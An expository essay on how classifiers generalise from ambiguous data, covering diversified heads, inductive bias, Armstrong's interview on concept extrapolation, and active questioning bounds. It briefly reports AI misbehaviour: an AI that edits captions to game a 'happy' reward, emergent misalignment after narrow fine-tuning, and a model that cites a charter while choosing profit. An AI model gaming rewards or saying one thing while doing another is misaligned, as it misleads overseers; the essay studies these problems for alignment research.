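The results on Waterbirds were similar. Without pretraining, the D-BAT and DivDis heads had agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.91, higher than the intended labelling's 0.84, but their worst-group accuracy was below 30 per cent. With pretraining, the agreement scores barely changed, but worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1 per cent for D-BAT and 81.3 per cent for DivDis. Pretraining seems to have led the heads to different orderly rules, closer to the intended one.

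If many such rules are natural for a network, a few extra heads could all be distinct and still miss the intended concept. Benoit and colleagues cite earlier work that found many such labellings on CIFAR-10 that do not match human categories. The flat scores are therefore poor evidence that two heads cover everything worth covering. But they do suggest that, with these methods, a developer whose two heads don't include an adequate classifier should try a different pretrained network before adding a third head.

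## Do only a few of the ambiguities matter?

The difficulty of training many useful heads would matter less if most hypotheses that fit the training data made no practical difference. Armstrong takes this view in the AXRP interview. The host, Daniel Filan, suggests that concepts must be splintering all the time, because the world always has something new in it. Armstrong agrees that the space of possible extrapolations is "always huge and growing", but says that the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He would also accept any adequate extrapolation. For example, he thinks many trade-offs between liberty and the absence of pain would lead to very good worlds.

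Armstrong compares the growing number of hypotheses to the possible arrangements of atoms in a room. Adding atoms vastly increases the number of arrangements, but physicists can still simplify or work with averages. Averaging works for pressure because nearly all the arrangements produce almost the same pressure. If all hypotheses count equally, averaging predicts nothing on mixed patterns, because the Boolean functions that fit the training data split evenly on each one. The comparison holds only if something removes most of these functions or gives them little weight. The target data, human judgements of relevance and the inductive bias of training could each do some of this.

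### What unlabelled data can settle

In the double-MNIST example, the unlabelled images determine which features disagree. More generally, suppose k features always agree in the source data, and only m mixed patterns of them occur in the target data. Rules that fit the source data and depend only on these features can then differ only on those m patterns, so they behave in at most 2^m ways on the target data, however large k is. For example, ten features allow 2^1022 functions that fit the source data. If the target data contain only three mixed patterns, those functions behave in eight different ways there.

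This is a large reduction, but each new pattern that appears after deployment doubles the number of behaviours. A sample of target photographs can easily miss rare patterns. A pattern that occurs in one photograph in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random set of 1,000. For a pattern that occurs once in 10,000, the chance is 90 per cent, yet the pattern would appear in about 100 of the next million photographs the system processed.

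A developer can get some warning of unseen patterns from a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The chance that the next example will show a new pattern is roughly the share of examples in the sample whose pattern occurs only once. If 20 of 1,000 target photographs each have a pattern that no other photograph shares, about 2 per cent of later photographs should show a new pattern. But this assumes that the developer knows which features to check, and that later photographs come from the same source as the target data. An AI system can break the second assumption by its own actions. In Armstrong's version of the captioned faces, an AI rewarded for "happy" images gains the ability to change the text on them, and so produces unsmiling faces captioned HAPPY.

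The developer therefore has to revise the set of heads when new patterns arrive, but doesn't necessarily have to start again. If a person has labelled an example of each of the m old patterns, the developer can add those examples to the source data, and j new patterns then leave only 2^j behaviours to separate. Ten patterns that arrive one at a time would require ten choices between two behaviours instead of one choice among 1,024.

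This seems to me the best answer to the counting argument, provided that somebody notices each new pattern before the system acts on it. The existing heads may not reveal a new pattern, since they could all treat it the same way. The problem was easy to see in Leask and colleagues' tank experiment, because most of the unlabelled images that the first classifier scored highest for tanks had no tanks in them. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 images would be harder to notice.

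### The blockchain example

Filan uses Bitcoin's *blockchain*, the public record of its transactions, to test the idea that most changes are irrelevant. The blockchain reaches a new record length almost every day. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. Their behaviour so far fits both the goal "keep the balance high" and the goal "keep the balance high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low". Target data cannot be used to distinguish these goals in advance, because producing a realistic example of a longer blockchain would require solving hard computational problems. Cautious mixing does not help either, because the two goals are exact opposites beyond that length.

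Armstrong replies that such a rule needs evidence in its favour, and compares it to "grue", a colour the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. An object is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined by then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but nobody expects the later ones to be blue. Armstrong thinks extrapolations of values should ignore unexplained flips in the same way. If the person wanted a low balance later, there should be some trace of it, such as a stated plan to cash out on a particular date.

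Filan contrasts the longer blockchain with someone turning off everyone's consciousness. Neither appears in past data, but the longer blockchain should change almost nothing about our values, while turning off consciousness should change almost everything about them. Armstrong accepts that we use human judgement to tell the two apart. Filan then asks how a programmer would get that judgement into the system.

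Armstrong suggests giving more weight to simple rules, but does not want to rely too much on this. Another suggestion is to average over the possible extrapolations so that odd ones cancel out, because for every rule that reverses a preference, another strengthens it. Filan objects that the average of a preference and its reverse is zero, which would leave the system indifferent. The arithmetic supports this worry, since a reversal changes a value of 1 to −1, and the average returns to 1 only if an equally probable rule raises the value to 3. Whether the two changes are equally probable depends on the prior, and Armstrong proposes taking that prior partly from the rest of human values, which do not suddenly reverse for no reason.

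People also have *meta-preferences*, preferences about what their own preferences should be. If asked, most would say they do not want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows. Armstrong acknowledges that using such answers requires assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values. Programmers can also build in judgements by hand, sometimes without realising it. For example, a filter that treats any article written as a list as likely clickbait contains a judgement about what is bad for readers.

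All of this probably handles the blockchain case, because people agree that the blockchain's length is irrelevant. It helps less with an unforeseen change whose importance people dispute. "Do not reverse a preference without a reason" is a sensible instruction, but following it still requires a standard for what counts as a reason.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same few rules?

A developer could also ignore a hypothesis if training almost never produced it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to answer "yes" or "no" to strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the *equal-count rule*, the answer is "yes" if a string has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the *nested rule*, the parentheses must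 also pair up properly, so "(())" passes and ")(" fails.

The researchers trained networks with one, two or three layers and varied their width, starting weights, order of training data and *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large weights. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the kind they were trained on. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but were not properly nested. The training data did not determine the answers for these strings, so 2^1000 sets of answers were possible.

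| Behaviour on the 1,000 test strings | Networks |
|---|---|
| Followed the equal-count rule on every string | 66 |
| Followed the nested rule on every string | 3 |
| Followed the nested rule on at least 90% of strings (including those three) | 28 |
| Answered "yes" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis | 18 |

Many of the networks therefore clustered around a few simple rules, far fewer than 2^1000. Li and colleagues saw two similar clusters among 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. Models in one cluster moved the first auxiliary verb to the front, and models in the other moved the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" But they disagree on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

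Only 53 per cent of the parenthesis networks clustered around either the equal-count or the nested rule, even counting networks that departed from the rule on up to a fifth of the test strings. Among three-layer networks, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could move a network's score on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

The 18 networks that judged new strings by their first symbol are a problem for Armstrong's argument. This rule gets many of the training strings wrong, and the networks did not use it on familiar strings. Much like Filan's bank customer, they behaved differently on new data, although nothing in the training data required this change. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early in training survived and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. With weight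 decay, every one-layer network learned the equal-count rule, so a mild pressure towards simplicity was enough to prevent the change in this case.

Li and colleagues could also often predict a network's rule before showing it any conflicting strings. Among the two- and three-layer networks, they looked for attention patterns that tracked where a familiar string broke the nesting. Of the networks with such a pattern, 96 per cent followed the nested rule on most test strings, though this check missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule. A developer with a similar test for larger systems could check what a head had learned without waiting for the deciding cases to appear.

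### Many labellings that networks find natural

Photographs offer many more regularities to learn than the parenthesis task, which has few obvious ones. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) searched for labellings of the CIFAR-10 photographs that networks learn consistently. They used the agreement score that Benoit and colleagues later applied to diversified heads. One network generated labellings, and two others trained on each labelling from different starting points. The algorithm adjusted the first network to raise the agreement between the other two on unseen images, and to make the labellings differ from one another.

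The search produced 32 labellings that networks learned about as consistently as human categories. On average, two labellings agreed on 51 per cent of images, after reversing one if that improved the match. This reversal makes 50 per cent the lowest possible figure, so the labellings were almost unrelated. The number 32 came from a setting the researchers chose, and they say their method may not find every such labelling.

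Some of the labellings seemed to depend on colour, such as blue against orange, while others had no obvious meaning. Atanov and colleagues also built a labelling by hand that depends only on how green a single pixel is. Networks trained on it reached 96 per cent accuracy, although a person looking at the photographs would see no pattern. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so there are 3,072 rules of this kind, though rules based on neighbouring pixels would often produce similar labels.

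These results show that networks can learn many unrelated rules when someone supplies the labels. But with ambiguous data, each rule must also fit the labels that the developer already has. If ten labellings were independent, they would all agree on only one image in 2^9, or about 98 images in a collection of 50,000. A large and varied source set therefore rules out most unrelated labellings. The remaining ones either match the intended concept because of how the data were collected or differ from it only in unfamiliar cases.

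When a rival hypothesis does fit the training data, networks often learn it. Atanov and colleagues selected training images on which a human labelling and a discovered one agreed, and test images on which they disagreed. The networks generally followed whichever labelling had the higher agreement score. When the scores were close, the networks followed neither labelling but in most cases still agreed with one another, apparently because they had learned a third rule that the researchers had not planned for.

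### Language models trained on ambiguous examples

Experiments with language models also show that inductive bias decides between rules that fit the same examples, and that earlier training can change this bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents before fine-tuning. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each copy extended the examples to other subjects according to the value in its own documents.

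Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a larger test in which models assigned ships to trade routes. All 8,192 fine-tuning examples fitted both of two motives, maximising profit and following a charter of rules. Before fine-tuning, the models had trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents and other text. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and one trained on text about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

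This narrowing was fragile. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the first figure from 90 to 13 per cent and the second from 92 to 46 per cent. In a smaller model, the charter documents also had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced fine-tuning on worked examples. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

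The researchers could not detect the change by talking to the models. The charter-trained model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the 164 conflicting examples, although its choices were very different. So to find out which hypothesis a language model has learned, a developer needs to observe its behaviour where the hypotheses conflict. The study was designed around two motives, so it does not show how many others could have fitted the examples.

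The variety of the training data also matters. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained models on data in which particular tokens always played the same roles, so a model could learn either these associations or the underlying abstract rule. When the researchers reversed the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained with larger vocabularies still applied the rule.

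In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule on one such task to look for alternative solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well. This is some evidence that training keeps returning to similar solutions, but changing the schedule is a limited way to search for others. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects.

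Details that most people would call irrelevant to good behaviour, such as response length, can also change the result of training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in response length. When they evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

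### The intended concept must be among the favoured ones

Inductive bias reduces the number of heads a developer needs only if it favours the intended concept. The table shows how much this can matter for the parenthesis networks. It gives the number of independent training runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of getting each rule at least once, if the developer chose settings at random from those in the study.

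| Intended rule | Share of networks that learned it | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-count, on every test string | 24.4% | 11 |
| Nested, on at least 90% of test strings | 10.4% | 28 |
| Nested, on every test string | 1.1% | 269 |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of network. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nested rule, so training more of them would probably not help. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay followed it on most of the test strings. Heads trained to disagree might find a rarely learned rule sooner than independent runs would, though Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did not test this.

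Armstrong also thinks finding the right candidate is a bigger challenge than choosing it, and is fairly optimistic about finding it. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that its designers want more such videos. Armstrong expects another hypothesis, that the designers want real people to be happy, to come not far behind, because a system with a good model of the world already represents people and their moods. This second hypothesis would certainly fit the videos more easily than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong calls the expectation a strong belief but says it is unproven.

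The results on photographs are less encouraging. Most of the human labellings that Atanov and colleagues checked had no close match among the labellings their search discovered. More had one when the search started from a network pretrained to ignore changes such as altered colours. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, the discovered labellings all had agreement scores above 0.8, while human ones scored below 0.65. The researchers made the human labellings by dividing the object classes into two groups, which may have separated similar objects and made the task unusually hard. Even so, where a discovered labelling and a human one both fit the training images, a gap this large would favour the discovered one.

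## Can a few heads be combined to stand for many hypotheses?

So far the developer has kept one head and discarded the rest, which works only if one of the heads matches the intended concept. If the developer can combine heads instead, only some combination has to match it. For the captioned faces, one head for expressions and one for captions are enough to build all four rules that fit the photographs, including "both" and "either".

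Daniels and colleagues mention the possibility of combining heads in their formal account of ACE. They allow the final classifier to be some function of all the heads, and expect a "basis" of distinct concepts to help even when no single head is the intended one. They do not test such a function in their experiments.

With k features, k heads can express all 2^k − 1 conjunctions, so ten heads can express 1,023. Finding the right conjunction takes about k labels. The developer shows a person k target examples, each with a different feature missing and all the others present. If the person answers "no", the missing feature is required, and if "yes", it isn't. This works only if the target data contain all k kinds of example. A combining rule with no restrictions would need a label for every pattern in which some features are present and others are missing, which is 1,022 labels for ten features.

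A *weighted vote*, a common compromise, multiplies each head's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. With three heads and weights of 1, a threshold of 2.5 gives "all", 1.5 gives "majority" and 0.5 gives "any". The number of labels needed to fit a vote grows roughly in proportion to the number of heads, k, because the vote's VC dimension is at most k + 1.

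With three features, weighted votes can express 33 of the 64 rules that fit the source data. One of the 33 is the unwanted reversal of x₁ on mixed patterns, which is a majority vote that counts x₁ backwards. Weighted votes cannot express three-way parity, the "odd number" rule. The four patterns with an odd number of features (100, 010, 001 and 111) contain each feature twice in total, and so do the four with an even number (000, 110, 101 and 011), so the two groups have the same total score under any weights. But parity requires every odd pattern to score above the threshold and every even pattern at or below it, which would make the odd group's total larger.

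Adding a fourth head for the majority rule solves this. Counting the features present and subtracting 2 when the majority head outputs "yes" gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for zero, one, two and three features, which is parity. So the rules that a simple combination can produce depend heavily on what the individual heads have learned.

### Perpendicular directions and a few labels

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, built a working system along these lines. A fixed pretrained network first turns each image into a list of D numbers, such as 1,024. A *direction* is a set of weights on those numbers, which gives each image a score. The method then has three steps:

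1. Find the direction whose score best predicts the source labels.
2. Find the best direction perpendicular to the first, then the best one perpendicular to both, and so on until there are d directions.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the d scores, using M labelled examples from the target data.

The directions play the part of heads, and the classifier in the third step is the combining rule. The method uses no unlabelled target data. Up to constant factors, its error on the target data exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most

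‖(I − Π_d) w*‖ + (√d + B√log(1/δ)) / √M.

Here w* is the best linear classifier for the target data, and the first term is the length of the part of w* that the d directions cannot express. The second term accounts for the error from having few labels, where B is the largest possible penalty for a prediction and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The main part of the second term is √(d/M), so doubling the number of directions requires twice as many labels to keep it the same. Using 4 directions instead of all 1,024 numbers would cut the labels needed for this part by a factor of 256, but the first term stays small only if those 4 directions capture most of w*.

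Chen, Lee and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using 2 to 128 target labels per class on four of them and 1 to 5 on the others. They report gains of 5 to 15 per cent over earlier methods, such as fitting a linear classifier directly to all the numbers. The table compares the two approaches on Living17 (photographs of 17 kinds of animal) and FMoW (satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use).

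| Target labels per class | Living17, all numbers | Living17, Project and Probe | FMoW, all numbers | FMoW, Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

With five labels per class on Living17, randomly chosen directions also reached 99.2 per cent, so careful selection no longer mattered.

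Neither dataset has a planted rival concept, but the four-tile collages do, with complete correlation in the source data. On the collages too, Project and Probe was best or tied for best at every number of labels. It did better on the harder collage tests when it kept more directions, but a single direction was enough when the target data resembled the source data. The developer must therefore still decide how many directions to keep. Chen, Lee and colleagues used additional labelled target data to make this choice and to decide when to stop training, so the method used more labels than the training counts include.

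On Waterbirds, the first few directions included both the background and the bird. But 5 per cent of the source photographs break the correlation between them, so the labels themselves gave some reason to separate the two.

Complete correlation could hide a building block altogether. Suppose one of the network's numbers is +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and another is +1 for HAPPY and −1 for SAD. The two are always equal in the source photographs, so the best direction (with the usual penalty on large weights) gives them equal weight. Its score is their sum, which is zero for a smiling face captioned SAD. The missing building block is the first number minus the second, because adding this difference to the sum leaves only the expression. But the difference is zero on every source photograph, so nothing in the source data favours it over thousands of useless directions.

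Real networks are less symmetrical. If captions produce a cleaner signal than expressions, the first direction leans towards captions, and the direction perpendicular to it still partly predicts the label. This may be why the method works on the collages.

The example also shows that a head which mixes two concepts can still be useful. Daniels and colleagues suggest that DivDis tends to learn such interpolations between concepts, and connect this with its relatively poor accuracy over both concepts on realistic datasets. A combining rule can separate the concepts again if the heads mix them in different proportions and output graded scores. Much of the information needed for this is lost if the heads output only "yes" or "no".

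### One network with an index

A network can also represent many hypotheses by taking a second input. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) writes the output as f(x, z), where x is the image and z is a randomly chosen *index*. Each value of z gives a complete classifier. An ordinary ensemble of K networks is the special case in which z is a random whole number from 1 to K (*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023).

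Osband and colleagues explain the purpose with a drawing that a network rates as 50 per cent likely to be labelled "rabbit" and 50 per cent "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, in which case one person's answer is little help in predicting the next person's. Or people may all agree, but the network hasn't been trained on enough data to predict their answer, in which case one person's answer settles the rest. An epistemic network can represent the second situation by answering "rabbit" for half the values of z and "duck" for the other half. The captioned faces are an example of the second situation.

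Their *epinet* is a small network added to an ordinary one. It takes z and some of the larger network's internal features as input, and its output is added to the larger network's. Part of the epinet is random and fixed. The rest learns to give good predictions on the training data for every likely z, but predictions for different values of z can still differ on unfamiliar data. On ImageNet, with a z of 30 numbers, the combined network predicted combinations of labels better than 100 separately trained networks did, with fewer parameters than two of them.

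In a smaller test, the fixed part was eight tiny networks, and z supplied the weights for summing their outputs. This is close to using heads as a basis, and a developer could in principle fit z to a few target labels instead of choosing it at random. However, the tiny networks are random, and nothing in the training pushes one towards expressions and another towards captions. Osband and colleagues prove that a simple linear version approaches the correct range of hypotheses as the index gets longer, but they do not prove this for image networks or for an index of 30 numbers. Their image tests use standard datasets without a planted rival concept. An index can produce infinitely many classifiers without producing the intended one.

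### Rules written by language models

Hypotheses can also be built by combining words. A model that can write "smiling" and "captioned HAPPY" can also write "smiling and captioned HAPPY", so the combination needs no extra head. Hypotheses written in words may also be more likely to rely on concepts that people use than on stray pixels, but a developer would still need detectors to apply them to photographs.

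Asking a language model repeatedly for rules produces many duplicates. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, gave models examples of inputs and outputs and asked for a general rule, written in words and then as a Python program. They counted two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. On problems about lists of numbers that GPT-4o-mini failed to solve, 32 attempts produced an average of only 7.89 different programs. Making the model's word choices more random helped up to a point, after which the rules got worse.

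Their method, Mixture of Concepts, first prompts the model to list different concepts that might be relevant, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting". The model writes each concept with the earlier ones in its context, so this step resembles sequential diversification. The method then gives the model each concept separately as a hint for writing a rule, and keeps a rule that fits all the training examples. The table shows averages over four sets of problems, with eight rules per problem.

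| Model | Accuracy, independent attempts | Accuracy, Mixture of Concepts | Different rules, independent attempts | Different rules, Mixture of Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.2% | 43.7% | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 50.9% | 4.12 | 4.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 44.6% | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.7% | 47.8% | 3.81 | 4.53 |

When each model wrote only one rule, the hints did not consistently improve the scores, which suggests that the improvement comes from variety. But the improvement is modest, and the scores measure only whether the method solved a problem, not how many rules it found that fit the examples.

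*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of the valid hypotheses models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could find. It used problems for which every valid answer can be listed: causal diagrams, stacks of blocks seen from above, and logical formulas for how two parents' traits determine a third. As the list grew, the models often kept writing valid hypotheses, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the list. Changing the sampling procedure helped only partly. The test counts some logically equivalent formulas as separate answers, so a missed formula does not always mean a missed labelling rule.

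Drawing more samples from a model may not help if a few hypotheses have most of the probability. Suppose m hypotheses have a total probability of α. N independent samples include at most m different hypotheses from this group, and each sample has a 1 − α chance of falling outside it, so the expected number of different hypotheses is at most m + N(1 − α). If ten hypotheses share 99 per cent of the probability, 1,000 samples yield at most 20 different hypotheses on average. So although a language model can write almost any combination of concepts, it may never write the one the designers meant. Independent training runs have the same difficulty with rarely learned rules.

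### Can the data reveal the right building blocks?

A similar problem is *disentanglement*, which means learning to describe each image with a few numbers, each of which tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement is impossible from unlabelled data alone unless the learner has a suitable inductive bias.

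Two independent random numbers, a and b, illustrate the proof. If both follow the same bell curve centered on zero, then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. Suppose a and b determine every image. The second pair can describe exactly the same images, although changing either of its numbers changes both a and b. No number of images can show which pair is the "real" one. Locatello and colleagues prove that any set of two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution has infinitely many such alternatives, in which each new factor depends on all the original ones.

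They point out that real images may have structure that a well-chosen bias could exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no reliable way to recognise the good models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem does not account for the source labels used in concept extrapolation, but these labels don't remove the problem when the features are completely correlated in the source data. Suppose three yes-or-no features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, always agree in the source data but are independent in the target data, where each is present in half of the examples. The heads could be x₁, x₂ and a third that outputs "yes" when an odd number of the features are present. These heads fit the source labels, and on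 the target data they are independent and contain the same information as x₁, x₂ and x₃. But recovering even the simple concept x₃ from them requires a rule that outputs "yes" when an odd number of the heads do, which no weighted vote over the heads can express.

A set of k heads keeps all the information about k features if it gives a different combination of answers for each feature pattern. For three features, 120 sets meet this condition, and they are the same 120 that ACE's penalty did not distinguish between. For four features, there are (2⁴ − 2)!/4!, or about 3.6 billion. Learning building blocks therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of heads, but the number of ways to choose the blocks and the rule that combines them still grows exponentially. This is progress when the network's inductive bias or the developer already favours the right blocks, because a few heads and a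 few labels can then cover a very large family of concepts.

Correlated data can push a learner towards the wrong blocks. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when the true factors are correlated, a model that assumes they are independent can match the data perfectly only by mixing them. They saw this in pictures of simple objects after making object size correlate strongly with viewing angle. Size and angle averaged 0.38 on a score that rises as two factors become harder to separate, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair.

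Labelling the size and angle of 100 images reduced the score to 0.17. That is little labelling, but someone has to know which two factors are correlated, and the correlation in these images was strong, not complete. Pairs of images that differ in only one factor worked even better, often giving perfect separation without any factor labels. Neighbouring video frames can sometimes provide such pairs. For the captioned faces, two photographs of the same person under the same caption, one taken just before a smile and one during it, would help to separate expression from text. But the expression in one of them would not match the caption, so a developer who could collect such pairs would no longer have completely correlated data.

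## How many human answers does the choice take?

The developer has to train every head, but a single yes-or-no answer from a person can eliminate many of them. In the best case, each answer eliminates half of the remaining heads, so ten answers are enough to choose among 1,024 heads, and twenty are enough for a million.

### A bound for random labels

Lee and colleagues prove a bound for a simple way of choosing. A person labels m target examples picked at random, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. Suppose there are N heads, and the best is more accurate on the target data than the second best by a gap Δ. The developer finds the best head with probability at least 1 − δ if

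m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average over random samples is far from the true average. For any one head, the accuracy measured on m labels is off by more than Δ/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2). The probability that this happens to at least one of the N heads is at most N times as large. If no head is off by more than Δ/2, the best head still has the highest measured accuracy. Setting 2Ne^(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

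The table shows the number of labels for δ = 0.05.

| Heads | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 219 | 3,500 |
| 1,024 | 531 | 8,500 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 878 | 14,000 |

With a gap of 0.2, doubling the number of heads adds only about 35 labels. The gap matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of labels needed.

The gap tends to shrink as heads are added, because a larger set of hypotheses includes some closer to the intended one. Suppose there are k binary features, all 2^k patterns are equally common in the target data, and the developer has one head for every Boolean function that fits the source data. For any intended function, some other head differs from it on just one mixed pattern, so the gap is 1/2^k.

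| Features | Heads | Gap | Random labels, by the bound | Mixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 162 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 1/8 | 1,005 | 6 |
| 5 | about 10^9 | 1/32 | 50,000 | 30 |
| 10 | about 4.5 × 10^307 | 1/1,024 | 1.5 billion | 1,022 |

The bound is very loose here, because a person could choose between the heads by labelling one example of each mixed pattern. It also applies to finding the single best head, which a developer rarely needs. If any head within five percentage points of the best is good enough, 0.05 can replace the gap in the formula, however close together the heads are.

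The developer needs even fewer labels if one head is perfect and the person makes no mistakes, because the developer can then discard any head that gets a label wrong. A head that is wrong on more than a share ε of the target data gets m random labels all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so ln(N/δ)/ε labels are enough to remove all such heads with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 74 labels for two heads and 338 for 2^20. If the person instead gives wrong yes-or-no answers at random 10 per cent of the time, the measured gap shrinks by a fifth, and the 219 labels in the first table rise to 342.

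In practice, Lee and colleagues used far fewer labels, 16 by default. On images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better head when they labelled the example on which the heads differed most. When they chose examples at random, 32 labels were enough. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, DivDis with four target labels beat two methods that used 128 labels to train or fine-tune a classifier. All these experiments used two heads, so they do not test how the number of labels needed grows with the number of heads.

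### Choosing the questions

Labelling randomly chosen examples wastes answers on those that all the heads label the same way. *Active questioning* avoids this by choosing which examples the person sees. There are only 2^m possible sequences of m yes-or-no answers, so telling N hypotheses apart takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case. A procedure reaches this minimum if every question splits the remaining hypotheses in half.

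Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* illustrates halving with cut-off rules. Suppose a blood test indicates illness above an unknown cut-off, and there are 1,000 unlabelled readings. The cut-off can fall in 1,001 places among them. Asking about the middle reading rules out about half of these places, and repeating this finds the right one within ten answers. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. If any Boolean function is allowed, though, that logarithm still grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and 2^1022 candidate functions, even perfect halving takes 1,022 answers.

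Halving the number of hypotheses with each answer also requires suitable examples. Suppose the intended concept is one of 16 single features. A photograph that contains exactly eight of them splits the list in half, so four answers are enough with the right photographs. If every target photograph contains just one of the features, a "no" rules out only that feature, and the person may have to answer 15 questions. When each "no" rules out only one hypothesis, choosing among N hypotheses can take N − 1 answers.

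Dasgupta shows that this happens even with simple classifiers, such as straight lines that divide m points on a circle. One line can put all the points on the "no" side, and for each point another line can separate it from the rest. If the right answer is "no" everywhere, the developer can't be sure until a person has labelled all m points. On average over all the possible labellings, the developer needs only about log m answers. But for rules that give "yes" to exactly d of the m points, with d at least 2 and m at least 2d, every strategy needs at least m/8 answers on average.

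A developer could try to restore even splits by generating artificial examples, but Dasgupta warns that these can be unnatural and confusing for the person labeling them.

An obvious greedy strategy is to always ask about the example that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, weighted by their probabilities. Dasgupta proves that if the N hypotheses are equally probable, this takes at most 4 ln N times as many answers on average as the best possible strategy. That factor grows slowly with N, but it is already about 28 for 1,024 hypotheses, so the guarantee is fairly weak. Greedy questioning can do badly because it ignores how one answer affects the usefulness of later questions. For example, the hypotheses might form several clusters, each easy to search by halving, while the questions that identify the right cluster look unhelpful at first. The gap can be larger when the probabilities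 are unequal. For any n, Dasgupta constructs such a case where the best strategy averages fewer than three answers and the greedy one averages at least n/2.

The ranking in DivDis is close to this greedy rule. It scores each target example by the total difference between all pairs of heads, which is largest when confident heads split evenly. But DivDis picks all its examples in advance. With four heads, all 16 examples could split the heads into the same two pairs, and the answers would leave two heads tied. This can't happen with two heads. A developer with more than two should choose questions one at a time and drop the refuted heads after each answer.

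A few extra answers also help check whether the chosen head is right. Suppose none of 1,024 heads is right, and each matches any given answer half the time. After ten answers, about one head will have matched every one by luck. Seven more answers reduce that expected number to below 0.01.

### When the system must never guess

So far, the developer could ask all the questions before the system acted. But a deployed system gets new cases in an order nobody chose. If it must never act wrongly, it has to stop and ask a human whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree about the right answer.

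*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must, for each case, either answer accurately or output "I don't know". An adversary picks the intended hypothesis from a known set and also picks the cases. When the learner outputs "I don't know", it receives the correct answer. The aim is to limit how often this happens.

For a finite set of N hypotheses and error-free labels, the simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on a new case, the learner gives their common answer, which must be right because the intended hypothesis is among them. If they disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. The intended hypothesis is never eliminated, so the learner needs at most N − 1 answers.

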